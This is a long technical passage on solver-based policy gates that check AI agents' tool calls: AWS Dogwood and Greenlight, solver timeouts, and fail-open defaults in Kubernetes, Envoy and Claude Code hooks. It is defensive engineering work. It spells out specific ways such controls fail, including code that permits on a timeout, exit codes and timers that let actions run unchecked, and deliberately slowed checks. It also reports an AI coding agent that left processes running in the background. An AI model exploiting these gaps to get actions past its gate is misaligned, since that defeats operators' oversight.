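Dogwood, which AWS released in August 2026, extends Cedar with conditions on earlier calls. An example in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits an agent to sell shares only if, within the past hour, an approval tool returned "approved" for the same stock and number of shares. This is the flag technique, except that the gateway keeps the record. It records each call and its result, and the policy engine checks this record when the agent proposes a sale.

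Evaluation can take longer as the record grows. AWS limits each policy engine to 25 policies of this kind, each policy to three conditions on the past, and each condition to the last 24 hours. It also publishes the evaluation time as a metric, so operators can measure the delay. In log-only mode, they can see what a new policy would have decided before they let it block anything.

In exchange, the operator loses part of the analysis. InfoQ reports that Cedar's automated reasoning tools do not support conditions on the past, and that AWS built a separate language for this reason. A bank could enforce "approval before sale" on every call, but it could not use those tools to prove that no sequence of calls gets around the rule.

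AWS Greenlight, available as a preview since December 2026, appears to fill some of that gap. A language model drafts the policies from a company's procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning then checks for conflicts between the rules and for ways the agent could reach resources it should not. According to Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), a Chinese trade-press article, the solver searches every order in which the agent could call its tools for one that breaks a rule. It also looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together, such as reading customer records and sending email.

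Once a team approves the policies, Greenlight deploys them to AWS's gateway or to Strands Box, a sandbox that AWS describes as powered by Dogwood, and the policies then apply to every tool call. Before approving a change, the team can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. A proof alone would not show that a rule is too strict, because a rule that refuses every refund also satisfies "no refund may exceed the price paid".

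### Which questions cannot move earlier

Most rules can be checked before deployment, even though nobody yet knows which order a conversation will concern or what the customer paid. A solver can prove, for example, that every refund the policy permits is at most the price paid, whatever that price is. At run time the gate then only has to insert the actual numbers.

The exception is a call whose argument describes a set of cases. Suppose an agent manages shared folders and proposes a new access policy for one of them. The gate has the full text, but it must consider all possible users to determine whether the policy would let an outsider in. Nobody could have checked this before the agent wrote the policy, so the solver has to run while the agent waits. A database query raises the same problem if the gate must check whether the query could ever return another customer's records.

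Obligations about later steps can move earlier in part. Consider again the shop that requires a confirmation after every refund and forbids messages to customers who have opted out. Two flags describe the situation, and before deployment a program can work out which combinations still allow the agent to comply:

| Confirmation owed | Customer opted out | Can the agent still comply? |
|---|---|---|
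| No | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes, by sending the confirmation |
| No | Yes | Yes, by making no refund |
| Yes | Yes | No |

The gate refuses any call that leads to the last row, such as a refund to a customer who has opted out. Agent-C would also refuse that refund, but the gate reads the answer from a table instead of searching for it.

The same method detects the contradiction between the two rules that could keep Z3 running for two minutes. One rule required a log entry after every message, and the other required a message to a supervisor after every log entry. Two flags record whether the agent owes a log entry and whether it owes a message, which gives four states. The agent starts out owing nothing, but its first message moves it to one of the other three states, and no call ever returns it to owing nothing. A program can establish this by trying every kind of call in every state,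 so the shop learns about the contradiction before any customer is involved.

These tables can become too large. Twenty independent obligations give more than a million states, and a running total in cents multiplies that number further. The engineer may then need a solver after all, or a separate table for each small group of rules.

A table also can't account for everything that happens outside the gate. The customer may opt out between the refund and the confirmation, which leads to the last row without any tool call. The agent may also never send the confirmation, and a gate that can only refuse calls can't make it do so. He and colleagues verify that every complete path through a plan includes the required later steps, and they check again when the task ends. By then a missing confirmation is a violation that someone has to repair. Rules about what must eventually happen are still on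 Dogwood's roadmap, according to InfoQ. A simpler remedy is for the shop to replace the two tools with one that makes the refund and sends the confirmation.

Permissions can also change during a task, for example when an agent needs another tool and a manager grants it. The change may invalidate earlier proofs. In Cedar, however, forbid rules override permit rules. If a solver has proved that the forbid rules block every refund made more than 90 days after the order, no new permit rule can let such a refund through. The gate can therefore accept new permits immediately without losing this guarantee, and the solver only has to repeat proofs that relied on the absence of a permit. Operators who expect requests for new permissions should therefore write their most important limits as forbid rules.

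Rules about earlier calls are more awkward to change. Adding or updating one in AWS's gateway invalidates the active sessions under those rules. The agent's next request fails, and the agent has to start a new session with an empty history. Approvals from the old session no longer count, so a sale may need a second approval.

An empty history can also be unsafe. Suppose a rule forbids external email after the agent has read confidential data. A new session has no record of the reading, but the confidential text may still be in the model's context. The caller chooses the session's identifier, and AWS notes that starting a new session resets any limit on the number of calls. Ordinary software, not the model, should therefore assign the identifiers, and it needs its own way to carry restrictions from one session to the next.

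### What a proof about a policy assumes

A proof applies to the tools as the formula describes them. Dickson notes in CBINEWS, citing AWS's documentation, that Greenlight's analysis assumes tools correctly report what they did. If an identity check returns "verified" for the wrong person, the gate will let that person's request through without breaking any rule. The analysis also has no information about who is an administrator unless a rule or a tool call provides it. Its permission check covers only the gateway and runtime that the operator names, so it does not rule out the agent reaching the same data through another gateway. The analysis is also inconclusive on some questions.

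Palumbo and colleagues similarly assume that the gate intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and that the facts it receives describe events correctly. Analysing the policy can't establish either assumption, so an engineer has to inspect the software around the agent, for example to check whether a shell command could issue a refund without going through the refund tool.

A gate can test some assumptions while the agent works. He et al. compare each tool's result with what its description guarantees. If a cancellation tool returns a reservation that is still active, the system stops the task, because proofs based on that description are no longer reliable. But the comparison happens after the tool has run, so it could reveal that a refund was for the wrong amount but could not prevent it.

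The policy may also fail to express what the company wants. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst in the CBINEWS article, points out that a finance department can set a refund limit, but a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers. Even precise rules are easy to get wrong. He et al. wrote 98 formulas for their three benchmarks with the help of a language model and compared them with the written policies clause by clause. They still had to correct some formulas and add missing ones when they audited their experimental results.

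## Stopping the solver on time and testing that the limit holds

When an agent writes a new access policy for a shared folder, it has to wait while the solver checks the policy. Whatever time limit the operator sets, some checks will run past it. To enforce the limit, the gate can rely on the solver's own timer, cap the number of steps the solver takes, or end the solver's process from outside.

| Kind of limit | Same outcome on every run? | Can it overrun? | Is the solver usable afterwards? |
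|---|---|---|---|
| Solver's own timer | No, it depends on the machine and its load | Yes | Yes |
| Step count | Yes, for the same build and platform | Yes, sometimes by an hour | Usually |
| Killing the process | No | Hardly | No, a new process has to start |

### Why the solver's own timer can overrun

Z3 and cvc5 both accept a time limit for each query, in milliseconds. cvc5's *Resource limits* explains that the solver records units of work as it simplifies a formula, makes guesses or calls a theory solver, and checks whether the time limit has passed each time it records work. If it has, the solver continues until its internal data are consistent, then returns unknown with the reason. The same process can then check the next refund. But if a subroutine runs for a long time without recording any work, the limit has no effect until that subroutine finishes.

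Z3's timer has the same weakness. A June 2026 fix to Z3 addressed a failure on a file of 13 queries, each with a limit of 100 ms. Z3 was generating example terms to try in a quantified formula. It kept at most 20, but could generate and discard any number while looking for the next one to keep. After 100 ms the timer set a stop flag, but the loops generating the terms never checked it. The first query was still running after 30 seconds. With the fix, it returned unknown after 0.14 seconds. The faulty loops were new, so an engineer who had tested the limit on an older version of Z3 would have seen it work.

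cvc5 also has an option called `tlimit`, which covers the whole run and ends the process through an interrupt from the operating system. It works only when cvc5 runs as a separate program. If the gate loads cvc5 as a library, setting `tlimit` has no effect, and a gate with no other limit could wait forever.

### Counting steps instead of time

With a time limit, whether the solver finishes checking a refund can depend on the time of day. The same search might take 780 ms on a quiet night but 900 ms at the busiest time of day, when the gate would cut it off. AdaCore's *How to Run GNATprove*, a guide to a program verifier for the Ada language, therefore recommends a limit on reasoning steps when results must be repeatable. Z3's version of this limit is `rlimit`. According to Dafny's documentation, Z3's count is the same whenever the same build runs on the same platform, while its running time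 also depends on other processes and on changes in the processor's speed.

A limit on Z3's steps converts poorly into milliseconds. In *what is the relation between options rlimit and timeout*, Schwerhoff asked whether a limit of 1,000 steps meant 1,000 ms, and the Z3 developer Christoph Wintersteiger said no. The steps are something like "basic operations", and their definition can change when Z3 is upgraded. Lopes (2020), in *Limit Z3 without timeouts*, adds that the operations come from very different algorithms, so one query may reach the limit after 10 seconds and another after a minute.

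The most detailed data come from *Taming Z3 query times*, a proposal for the Clang static analyzer. The analyzer searches C and C++ code for bugs and uses Z3 to discard false alarms. In more than 200 projects, most queries took 20 to 50 ms. A few ran for over an hour but used hardly any steps, so a step limit alone would not have stopped them. The proposal combined a limit of 400,000 steps with a time limit of 300 ms.

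The short time limit made the analyzer less consistent. Users found that two identical runs reported different bugs, and LLVM's *Restore the original timeout of 15s* brought back the longer limit. One user still saw differences with only the step limit active. That doesn't prove Z3's step count is unreliable, because the analyzer has other sources of randomness.

A gate with a one-second time limit can't wait 15 seconds, so the results of a few borderline checks will vary with load. A lower step limit would end more long searches before the timer does, but it would also cut off some queries that run through many steps quickly.

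### Killing the process and capping memory

The operating system can end a process whatever its code is doing. For this to help, the solver has to run in its own process, because ending a solver inside the gate's process would end the gate too. Somebody also has to remember to set the limit. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had an AI coding agent write a complete SMT solver. The agent ran the solver without a time limit and left long-running processes in the background, which nobody noticed at first. The researchers then added a permanent instruction to start every run with `timeout`, a command that ends a program after a set time.

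The timer has to measure how long the customer waits. A note on de Moura's *timeout.cpp* (2006), part of Z3's code, says that Z3's `-T` option measures clock time, while the operating system's `ulimit -t` measures processor time. Processor time doesn't increase while a process waits for the processor, so a query limited to one second of it could take ten seconds on a busy machine. Debian's manual page gives `-T` in seconds, which is too coarse for a limit of 800 ms, so the gate needs its own timer.

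For the 800 ms that the refund budget allows for solving, the limits could work together like this:

```
  0 ms   start the query, with a step limit
700 ms   the solver's own timer runs out
750 ms   still no answer: kill the process, start a replacement
800 ms   latest time to record the outcome
```

These times are assumptions, and the gap before the kill should match how long the solver usually takes to stop. In most cases the solver's own timer will end the search and leave the process running for the next check. The gate has to discard any answer that arrives after it records a timeout. Otherwise a refund could go through after the agent has told the customer that it didn't.

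The gate should also confirm that the solver process has ended. A 2024 Z3 bug report describes a step-limited run that produced output but kept running for a long time.

The solver also needs a memory limit, because a search can fill the machine's memory before it reaches its time limit and crash other processes. S. K. (2025), in *CP-SAT solver takes way too long to shut down*, reported that an optimisation solver with a time limit of 540 seconds kept running until memory ran out. According to Microsoft's guide to Z3, its solving steps have no memory limit by default.

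Lopes advises against Z3's hard memory limit, because Z3 can't recover after reaching it, and suggests the softer `memory_high_watermark` setting. The gate can set this limit below a hard cap that the operating system enforces on the process. The engineer has to test the cap on the system that will run the gate. AdaCore, for example, notes that its verifier's memory limit currently does nothing on macOS, so a test on a developer's Mac could be misleading.

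### A staged check

A gate can keep most calls away from the solver by first trying methods that need less computation. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) does this when checking proposed safety proofs for physical systems such as vehicles. It evaluates each proposal at 5,000 sample points and discards it if any point fails. Only proposals that pass at every point go to Z3, Yices or cvc5. If one solver fails, the system can switch to another or adjust the time limit.

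The gate could likewise first test the agent's new access policy for the shared folder on a list of known outsiders, and refuse the policy if it gives any of them access. The solver would then have to consider all possible users only for policies that pass.

Suppose that such a gate has the following delays, which are invented:

| Share of calls | How the check ends | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | Evaluation settles it | 1 ms |
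| 2.9% | The solver answers | at most 50 ms |
| 0.1% | The gate cuts the solver off | 200 ms |

The mean delay is then at most

```
0.97 × 1  +  0.029 × 50  +  0.001 × 200  =  2.62 ms
```

The median check takes 1 ms, 99.9% finish within 50 ms, and the other 0.1% take 200 ms. These delays would hardly matter to a customer.

The solver leaves 0.1% of all calls unanswered, but only 3% of calls reach it, so it fails on 1 in 30 of the calls it receives. The overall share looks small because it includes the 97% of calls that are easy and never reach the solver. For a task with 200 checks, the earlier target was 1 unanswered check in 20,000. To meet it, the solver could fail on only 1 in 600 of the calls it receives. Alternatively, the operator could rewrite the rules so that only 0.15% of calls need the solver, provided those calls are no harder than the ones it receives now.

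A limit of 10 seconds would raise the mean to at most 12.42 ms, which is still small, but the limit would affect the machines that run the solver much more.

### How slow queries block fast ones

Suppose the gate has four workers, each of which runs one solver query at a time. A query that never finishes occupies its worker until the time limit, so the average number of workers stuck on such queries is

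```
slow queries per second × time limit in seconds
```

With a time limit of 10 seconds, 0.4 slow queries a second are enough to occupy all four workers. Shortening the limit to 200 ms raises that threshold to 20 a second. If 1 tool call in 1,000 is slow, these rates correspond to 400 and 20,000 tool calls a second.

All four workers can be stuck at once well before the average number stuck reaches four, because slow queries sometimes arrive close together. At 0.1 slow queries a second and a limit of 10 seconds, one worker is stuck on average. If the queries arrive at random, the chance that all four are stuck is roughly 2% by standard queueing formulas. An easy refund check that arrives then waits about two seconds for a free worker, so it will usually time out too. With a limit of 200 ms, all four workers would almost never be stuck at once.

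Retries can make this much worse. If an agent responds to each timeout by proposing three similar calls that are also slow, 0.1 slow queries a second become 0.4, and the workers have no time left for anything else.

Slow queries clustered in the Clang analyzer, which groups reports that may describe the same bug and checks them one after another. One group had about 500 reports, and Z3 could take 10 seconds on each, or more than an hour for a single result. The reports probably shared a difficult part of their formulas. *Taming Z3 query times* simulated shorter limits for each query together with a rule that gave up on a group after its first timeout or after 700 ms in total. Across 471,489 simulated groups, total solving time fell from 4.2 to 1.6 hours, and the outcome changed for 310 groups, or 0.066%.

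A gate could cap the total solver time for one order or one task, so that an order with hundreds of items doesn't delay everyone else's refunds. It should also drop waiting checks whose deadline has passed, because an answer is no longer useful.

Someone who can influence the inputs to a check may be able to make it slow on purpose. This could help them get an action past a gate that fails open, or delay other users. The nearest evidence is an accidental slowdown. The person who proposed the analyzer had a query of about 120 lines that took a few milliseconds, and a version with about ten more lines was still running after an hour.

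Limiting the size of inputs reduces this risk but can't remove it, because some short formulas are also slow. Quotas for each agent limit the damage. If each agent can use only one worker at a time, a single agent can't occupy all four. The quota should also cover the customer's account, or a customer could get around it by opening several conversations.

### Getting more answers before the limit

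A solver process that stays running between checks saves the startup time and may reuse some of its earlier work. *Retry Z3 crosscheck queries on timeout*, a follow-up proposal for the Clang analyzer, reports an experiment in which the analyzer sent each query to the same running solver up to 21 times. Later attempts were usually faster than the first, and for a few queries much faster. A gate would gain less than this because it checks a different refund each time, whereas the experiment repeated the same query.

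A running process can also use more and more memory, or keep facts from an earlier check. If facts about the previous customer's gift card stay in the formula, the answer may be wrong. The gate should clear each call's facts before the next one and replace the process from time to time. It also needs a spare process ready whenever it kills one.

In incremental solving, the solver loads the policy once, then adds the facts about each call, checks them, and removes them again. Kamath and colleagues' gate, Agent-C, works this way, but they did not publish how much time this saved. Z3's default solver is weaker at simplifying formulas in incremental mode, so some queries that time out there finish at once with other settings. The time for a check can also depend on earlier checks, which makes a slow one harder to reproduce. An engineer should measure both modes on the gate's own formulas.

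**Cached results** are the fastest answers, as long as they still apply. The answer to a fixed formula never becomes outdated, but the facts behind the formula can change. If the gate stores "permit" under only the order number, it will permit a second refund for the same water bottle. It should store the answer under the policy version and every value used in the formula, and read those values again for each call.

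The key should also include the solver's version. According to its *prove.md* documentation, adacovex, a tool that stores proofs about Ada programs, includes the verifier's version so that a different version can never reuse an old proof. AdaCore's verifier can also repeat its stored proofs to confirm them, with slightly more time and steps than they originally took.

Caching helps little when every call has a new amount, but it helps more when the gate has reduced its inputs to a few categories. A cached timeout result needs an expiry time, since the same query may succeed when the machine is less busy.

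**Restarts** help when a search has started badly. A participant in the analyzer discussion gave a toy example in which a query takes less than 200 ms in 90% of runs and 2,000 ms in the rest. One run with a limit of 900 ms succeeds 90% of the time. With three runs of 300 ms, at least one succeeds 99.9% of the time, because the query fails only if all three start badly. This assumes that the runs are independent, so each needs a new random seed or a new order of lines. If the query always takes 400 ms, only the 900 ms run succeeds.

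In the analyzer, one retry reduced the number of bug reports that differed between identical runs from about 500 to between 50 and 100. That shows more consistent outcomes, but it doesn't show how many more queries got an answer. A comparison with a single longer limit was inconclusive:

| Configuration | Differences between two identical runs |
|---|---|
| Up to three attempts of 200 ms | 1 |
| One attempt of 600 ms | 56 |
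| Up to three attempts of 300 ms | 64 |
| One attempt of 900 ms | 69 |

The author considered all four results equally good within the noise, and the single difference in the top row probably lucky.

**Parallel solving** sends the same query to several solvers, or to copies of one solver with different seeds, and takes the first answer. AdaCore's verifier can run cvc5, Z3 and Alt-Ergo in parallel and stops the others when one succeeds. The guide gives no figure for the time saved, but on one set of queries described earlier, Z3 was on average more than 100 times as fast as cvc5.

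Different settings of the same solver can also complement each other. Janota and Olšák's solver solved 7,478 problems with one technique switched off and 7,468 with it on, although the technique made a considerable difference on some problems.

In the staged example, the solver fails on 1 in 30 calls. If a second solver failed equally often and independently, both would fail on only 1 call in 900, which is better than the required 1 in 600. But if 1 formula in 100 is too hard for both, the failure rate can't fall below 1 in 100, however many solvers the operator adds.

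Each extra solver also takes up a worker. If every slow query occupies two of the four workers, it takes only 10 slow queries a second to fill them, instead of 20. The gate can save work by starting the second solver only after 50 ms, when the first solver has answered all but 1 in 30 of its calls. That leaves the second solver 150 ms to answer.

The gate should accept only sat or unsat as the first answer, so that a quick "unknown" from one solver doesn't stop another that could finish. If one solver returns sat and another unsat, at least one of them has a bug, and the gate should treat the check as unanswered. A solver's own parallel mode can also have bugs. Before a 2026 fix, Z3's parallel mode ran until the time limit on a formula of a few lines instead of returning unknown.

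### Testing the limit

An engineer can test the whole arrangement before the gate controls any real refunds:

1. Record real tool calls together with the database values the gate read, so that a replay produces the same formulas. Add the largest orders and plenty of calls that the gate should refuse.
2. Replay the calls with the real time limit and again with a much longer one, such as 60 seconds. The longer run shows whether the unanswered checks needed another 50 ms or had no prospect of finishing.
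3. Repeat the replay with different seeds, names and orders of lines.
4. Replay the calls at the highest expected rate and then at twice that rate, on the hardware that will run the gate, with some endless queries mixed in.
5. Kill the solver in the middle of a check. Replace it with a dummy program that ignores requests to stop, and then with one that keeps allocating memory. Each time, confirm that the gate responds on time, the old process is gone and the next check gets the right answer.
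6. Count the unanswered checks by cause, by tool and by rule.

For program proofs, Dafny has a command that automates the repeats in step 3. Its documentation recommends keeping the standard deviation of the step count below 20% of the mean, and gives an example in which a conversion between integers and bit-vectors reached 47%. A companion tool can make a software build fail when a result exceeds such a bound, and a gate's engineers could run a similar check whenever someone edits the policy.

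The replay also has to be run again after every solver upgrade. Z3's developers keep a collection of queries with recorded answers and run them on new versions. Z3's *Bound ho_var term enumeration to fix MBQI timeout regression* (2026) records a query that returned unsat in early June but hit a 20-second limit later that month.

A log can record the wrong cause when the solver does not answer. In *Z3 reports high failure during timeout*, a user describes a run in which Z3 printed "timeout" but exited with the status that normally means success, and the surrounding tool recorded a solver failure. A gate that looked only at the exit status might mistake such a run for a completed check. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) groups unknown results, timeouts, solver failures and syntax errors as "unresolved". A gate can treat them alike when it decides about the refund, but the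 log should record them separately, because more time won't fix a syntax error.

The overall rate alone is not enough. Suppose a replay of 60,000 checks leaves 3 unanswered, exactly 1 in 20,000. If all 3 come from a group of 30 very large returns, customers making such returns face a failure rate of 1 in 10.

The engineer should set the pass mark before running the test. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 check in 20,000 goes unanswered, the test needs this many representative checks:

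| Unanswered checks in the test | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60,000 |
| 1 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 126,000 |

Ten versions of one refund with different seeds count as one check here. Late responses need a stricter pass mark because the gate controls its own timer and can kill the solver. Even one response after the time budget points to a fault in the gate or an overloaded machine, and the engineer should find the cause before the gate goes live.

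## How a timeout becomes permission or refusal

After the gate has stopped the solver and logged a timeout, it still has to permit or refuse the refund. A solver has three possible answers but a gate has only two, so every unknown has to become a permission or a refusal. Engineers don't always make this choice deliberately. It can result from how someone wrote an `if` statement, or from a default in another program between the agent and the gate.

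### Two questions, three answers

A gate can ask the solver whether an action is compatible with the rules, or whether the action could violate them. The same answer leads to opposite decisions:

| Question to the solver | Sat | Unsat | Unknown, or no answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this action compatible with the rules? | Permit | Refuse | No basis for either |
| Can a violation occur? | Refuse | Permit | No basis for either |

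When the gate has one correct value for everything in the rule, both questions lead to the same decision. They lead to different decisions when a fact is missing or two facts contradict each other. The first question is too permissive when facts are missing, so a $5,000 refund for a water bottle was judged compatible with the rule when the gate had no price for the bottle.

With the second question, contradictory records can make the gate permit an action it should refuse. Suppose the order record gives the price paid as $54.04, the payment record gives $45.04 because of a typing error, and the gate loads both as the value of `paid`. No values can satisfy the formula, so the search for a violation returns unsat for any refund, and the gate permits $5,000. The first question also returns unsat, but the gate then refuses the refund.

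A gate that asks both questions can tell these cases apart:

| Compatible? | Violation possible? | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Sat | Unsat | The action complies, whatever the missing values are |
| Unsat | Sat | The action breaks the rules |
| Sat | Sat | It depends on a missing value |
| Unsat | Unsat | The facts contradict each other |

Asking both questions can also settle some checks that one would leave undecided. When rules contain quantifiers, solvers tend to find unsat more easily than sat, so a harmful action may get a quick unsat from the first question, and a harmless one from the second. The gate can refuse immediately on an unsat from the first question. Before it permits an action on an unsat from the second, it must establish that the facts are consistent, for example by reading each of them from a single record. Asking both questions adds a second solver query to every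 check.

### The innocent "else"

Both of these fragments use Z3 from Python. The first asks whether the call is compatible with the policy:

```python
solver.add(policy, facts)
if solver.check() == unsat:
    refuse(call)
else:
    run(call)        # sat, but also unknown
```

The second looks for a violation:

```python
solver.add(Not(policy), facts)
if solver.check() == sat:
    refuse(call)
else:
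    run(call)        # unsat, but also unknown
```

Both fragments let the refund through when Z3 reaches its 800 ms limit, although their logic looks sensible. They refuse only if the result shows a problem, and Z3 returns `unknown` when it times out. The fix is to test for the one answer that permits the call, which is `sat` in the first fragment and `unsat` in the second, and to put the refusal under `else`.

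If the solver runs in a separate process and the gate kills it, the gate gets an exception instead of an answer to compare. An exception handler that logs the problem and carries on has the same effect as the faulty `else`.

Ordinary tests don't catch this mistake, because both fragments permit a good refund and refuse a bad one, as the corrected versions do. Catching it requires a test with a stand-in solver that returns unknown and, for the exception handler, a test where the solver crashes.

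### What published checks do with the third answer

Agent-C, the gate that Kamath and colleagues built, permits a call only if the Z3 solver returns sat (satisfiable), so it fails closed and a timeout blocks the call. After the last allowed attempt, the model receives an error message that lists possible reasons but doesn't specify whether the call broke a rule or Z3 ran out of time.

Agent-C also runs a check when the model tries to end the session, to confirm that no required step is outstanding. Unless the solver returns sat, the algorithm returns an error instead of the agent's closing message. The error doesn't reverse a refund paid earlier in the session, so failing closed at this point protects much less than it does before the refund.

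Winston and colleagues give no rule for an unknown result. They say that the limit of three new attempts partly allows for solver failures, which suggests that a failed check blocks the call. But their description fits both the faulty fragment and the corrected one, so anyone who rebuilds the gate has to decide whether unknown allows or blocks the call. A timeout also needs its own message to the agent, because an unfinished search produces no unsat core to explain the refusal.

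AWS sells a solver-backed check on text that a language model writes, such as a statement that an employee qualifies for parental leave. It has more than three outcomes. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* lists seven, and four of them match the four rows above: valid, invalid, satisfiable and impossible. The other three cover text that the check could not fully translate or process:

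| Outcome | Meaning | AWS's advice |
|---|---|---|
| `translationAmbiguous` | The language models that translate the text into logic disagreed | Ask the user to clarify |
| `noTranslations` | Nothing in the text, or in part of it, matched the policy's variables | Serve the response unchecked, or use another kind of filter |
| `tooComplex` | The input exceeded processing limits | Split the input, or say that the response could not be verified |

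The last is the closest to a timeout. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* defines it as input with too much information to process within the service's "latency limits". AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* says that rules with exponents or irrational numbers might either produce this outcome or time out. An application therefore has to handle both.

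These checks only report an outcome; the application decides what to do with it, and can go wrong in several places. When a text contains several claims, the application is supposed to act on the worst outcome, but the ranking in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* leaves out `tooComplex`. AWS's sample code does better by ranking `tooComplex` as joint worst, along with any outcome it doesn't recognise.

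The sample code also has a gap. It returns `None` if the list of findings is empty, so an application that stops only on specified bad outcomes would continue. The list can easily be empty because some ways of calling the service require the developer to tag the text for checking. Without the tags, the service skips the check and the request still succeeds. AWS therefore tells developers to confirm that a usage counter in the response is above zero.

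Some of AWS's advice suits chat better than actions. Serving an unchecked reply about the weather does no harm, but a gate that permitted every action its policy had no variables for would let many actions through unchecked. AWS's flow chart for rewriting a faulty response ends, after the last attempt, with the best version so far and a warning, but a warning would not reverse an action such as a refund.

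### Defaults in the programs around the gate

A gate often runs as a separate service that another program calls. The calling program has its own timer and its own default for what to do if the gate doesn't respond.

Kubernetes, which runs software on many machines, can send each proposed change to an outside service called an admission webhook. Envoy, a proxy that passes requests between services, can ask an external authorization service about each request. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can call a hook before it runs a tool. The webhook, the authorization service and the hook could each use a solver to check the action.

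The time limits and defaults in the table come from Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, Envoy's *External Authorization*, older interface documentation for Envoy on pkg.go.dev, and Armadillo, a third-party reference for Claude Code:

| Calling program | Default time limit | Default when the gate does not respond | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes admission webhook | 10 s (allowed range 1 to 30 s) | Refuse | `failurePolicy: Fail` |
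| Envoy external authorization | 0.2 s | Refuse | `failure_mode_allow: false` |
| Claude Code hook over HTTP | 600 s | Continue | `onFailure`, in recent versions |

Copilot Studio, which lets the tool run after one second without a verdict, belongs with Claude Code.

An installed system may not use the defaults in the first two rows. Gatekeeper, a policy tool for Kubernetes, changes the setting to `Ignore`. According to Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed*, written for version 3.17, the cluster doesn't enforce the rules while Gatekeeper is down, and a later audit is supposed to find any violations that got in. An operator who had read only the Kubernetes documentation would expect a refusal. Envoy's official sample for an HTTP authorization server sets `failure_mode_allow` to `false`, but a DigitalOcean guide to reducing delays sets it to `true`, so the outcome of a timeout can depend on which sample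 an engineer copied.

The time limit can also differ from the one the operator chose. Red Hat's now-closed bug report *Webhook OpenShift timeout set to 13s* describes a version of its Kubernetes product that stopped waiting after 13 seconds even if the operator had configured a longer limit.

Claude Code's hooks take the most care, because most kinds of failure let the action continue. A hook that runs as a command reports its decision through its exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. Under Anthropic's rules, exit code 2 blocks the action, and other non-zero codes count as errors that don't block. This has two awkward consequences for a solver-based gate:

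- A Python program that crashes exits with code 1. If the gate can't load Z3, the tool call goes ahead.
- The `timeout` command exits with code 124 when it has to stop a program. A gate started this way fails open on exactly the checks that run too long.

Guides to hooks also get exit codes wrong. One Prompt Shelf article, on error handling, states that exit code 1 blocks the tool call, but another quotes the official warning that for most events only exit code 2 does. An engineer who read the first article would think the gate failed closed.

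When a hook calls a gate over HTTP, the action continues after a timeout, a failed connection or an error status, according to Armadillo. Hooks can also call a tool on a server that uses MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools. The action also continues if that server isn't connected or the tool reports an error, according to Anthropic's current reference. In both cases, the call then goes to Claude Code's normal permission system, which may still stop it or ask the user. Anthropic recommends that system over hooks for firm prohibitions, because one of the filters that decide when a hook runs is only best-effort.

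Recent versions of Claude Code have an `onFailure` setting for command and HTTP hooks. Setting it to `block` stops the action when the hook fails. An engineer who relies on this should test it with a hook that never returns as well as one that crashes.

### One call through two layers

Suppose a coding agent proposes a command that replaces the access policy of a shared folder. Claude Code sends the command to the gate over HTTP and waits at most one second, the limit the operator set. The operator has already allowed the command in the permission system and relies on the gate to catch bad policies. The gate gives its solver 800 ms and fails closed.

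On a quiet day, the solver starts at once and runs out of time after 800 ms. The gate sends back a refusal, and the command doesn't run. On a busy day, the query first has to wait for a free worker:

```
    0 ms   Claude Code sends the command to the gate
  400 ms   a worker becomes free and the solver starts
1,000 ms   Claude Code stops waiting, continues, and runs the command
1,200 ms   the solver's 800 ms are up; the gate logs "refused"
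```

The folder now has the new policy, but the gate's log records it as refused. Anyone who later searches that log for actions that went ahead without an answer from the solver will find none.

If the layers have opposite defaults, the outcome depends on which timer runs out first:

| Defaults | Gate's timer runs out first | Caller's timer runs out first |
|---|---|---|
| Gate refuses, caller permits | Refused | Permitted |
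| Gate permits, caller refuses | Permitted | Refused |

In the lower left entry, Kubernetes accepts the change even though the policy is set to `Fail`. Kubernetes applies `failurePolicy` only when the webhook fails to respond properly. If the gate stops waiting for the solver after 800 ms and returns "allowed", Kubernetes treats that as a normal response.

A system can have more than two timers. SUSE documents a time limit for evaluating policies inside its own webhook, separate from the Kubernetes time limit. Styra, the company behind Open Policy Agent, warns that an inefficient policy can keep the engine busy beyond the webhook's timeout.

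Each outer timer should be long enough for the inner one to expire and a response to come back, which works only if the gate's clock starts when the call arrives. A stronger arrangement, which doesn't depend on timers, is for the gate to sign its approval of a particular call. The program that changes the folder's policy then runs only with a valid signature. If any step times out, the command has no signature and can't run.

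### The case for refusing

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the classic argument for refusing access by default in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their principle of fail-safe defaults, which they credit to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, is that a system should deny access unless specified conditions for granting it are met. They argued that a design mistake in a mechanism that grants permission explicitly tends to cause a wrong refusal, which somebody soon notices, while a mistake in one that excludes people explicitly tends to let someone in, which can go unnoticed in normal use.

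The principle applies well to an unanswered check, since nobody has established that the action meets the conditions. Portal is a small policy gate for Kubernetes, and its *Fail-closed semantics* makes the same argument about outages: operators notice a broken gate that refuses everything "within minutes instead of months".

That part of the argument is weaker for single timeouts. A gate that refuses one refund in 20,000 doesn't cause an outage, and the customer's complaint may never reach the engineers. The operator has to count timeouts in either case. Kubernetes makes this easier by labelling rejections caused by webhook errors and timeouts separately from rejections the webhook decided on. But that count covers only rejections, so a timeout under `Ignore` doesn't appear in it.

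Refusing whenever the solver gives no definite answer also guarantees that every action that runs satisfies the formula, however slow the solver is. A gate that fails open guarantees this only for actions whose checks finish, so someone who can deliberately slow a check down can choose which actions run without a completed check.

### The case for permitting

If a gate that fails closed goes down, the agent can take no action, even a harmless one. Portal's design accepts this risk and requires at least two running copies of a gate that fails closed.

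Sometimes the refused action is the one that would have fixed the problem. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* describes two webhooks that must each approve the other's software before it can start. If both are down, neither can restart. Cisco warns that a single failed webhook request can keep core components from starting and bring down a whole cluster. An agent that restarts crashed services has the same problem if one of those services is the one that must approve its actions.

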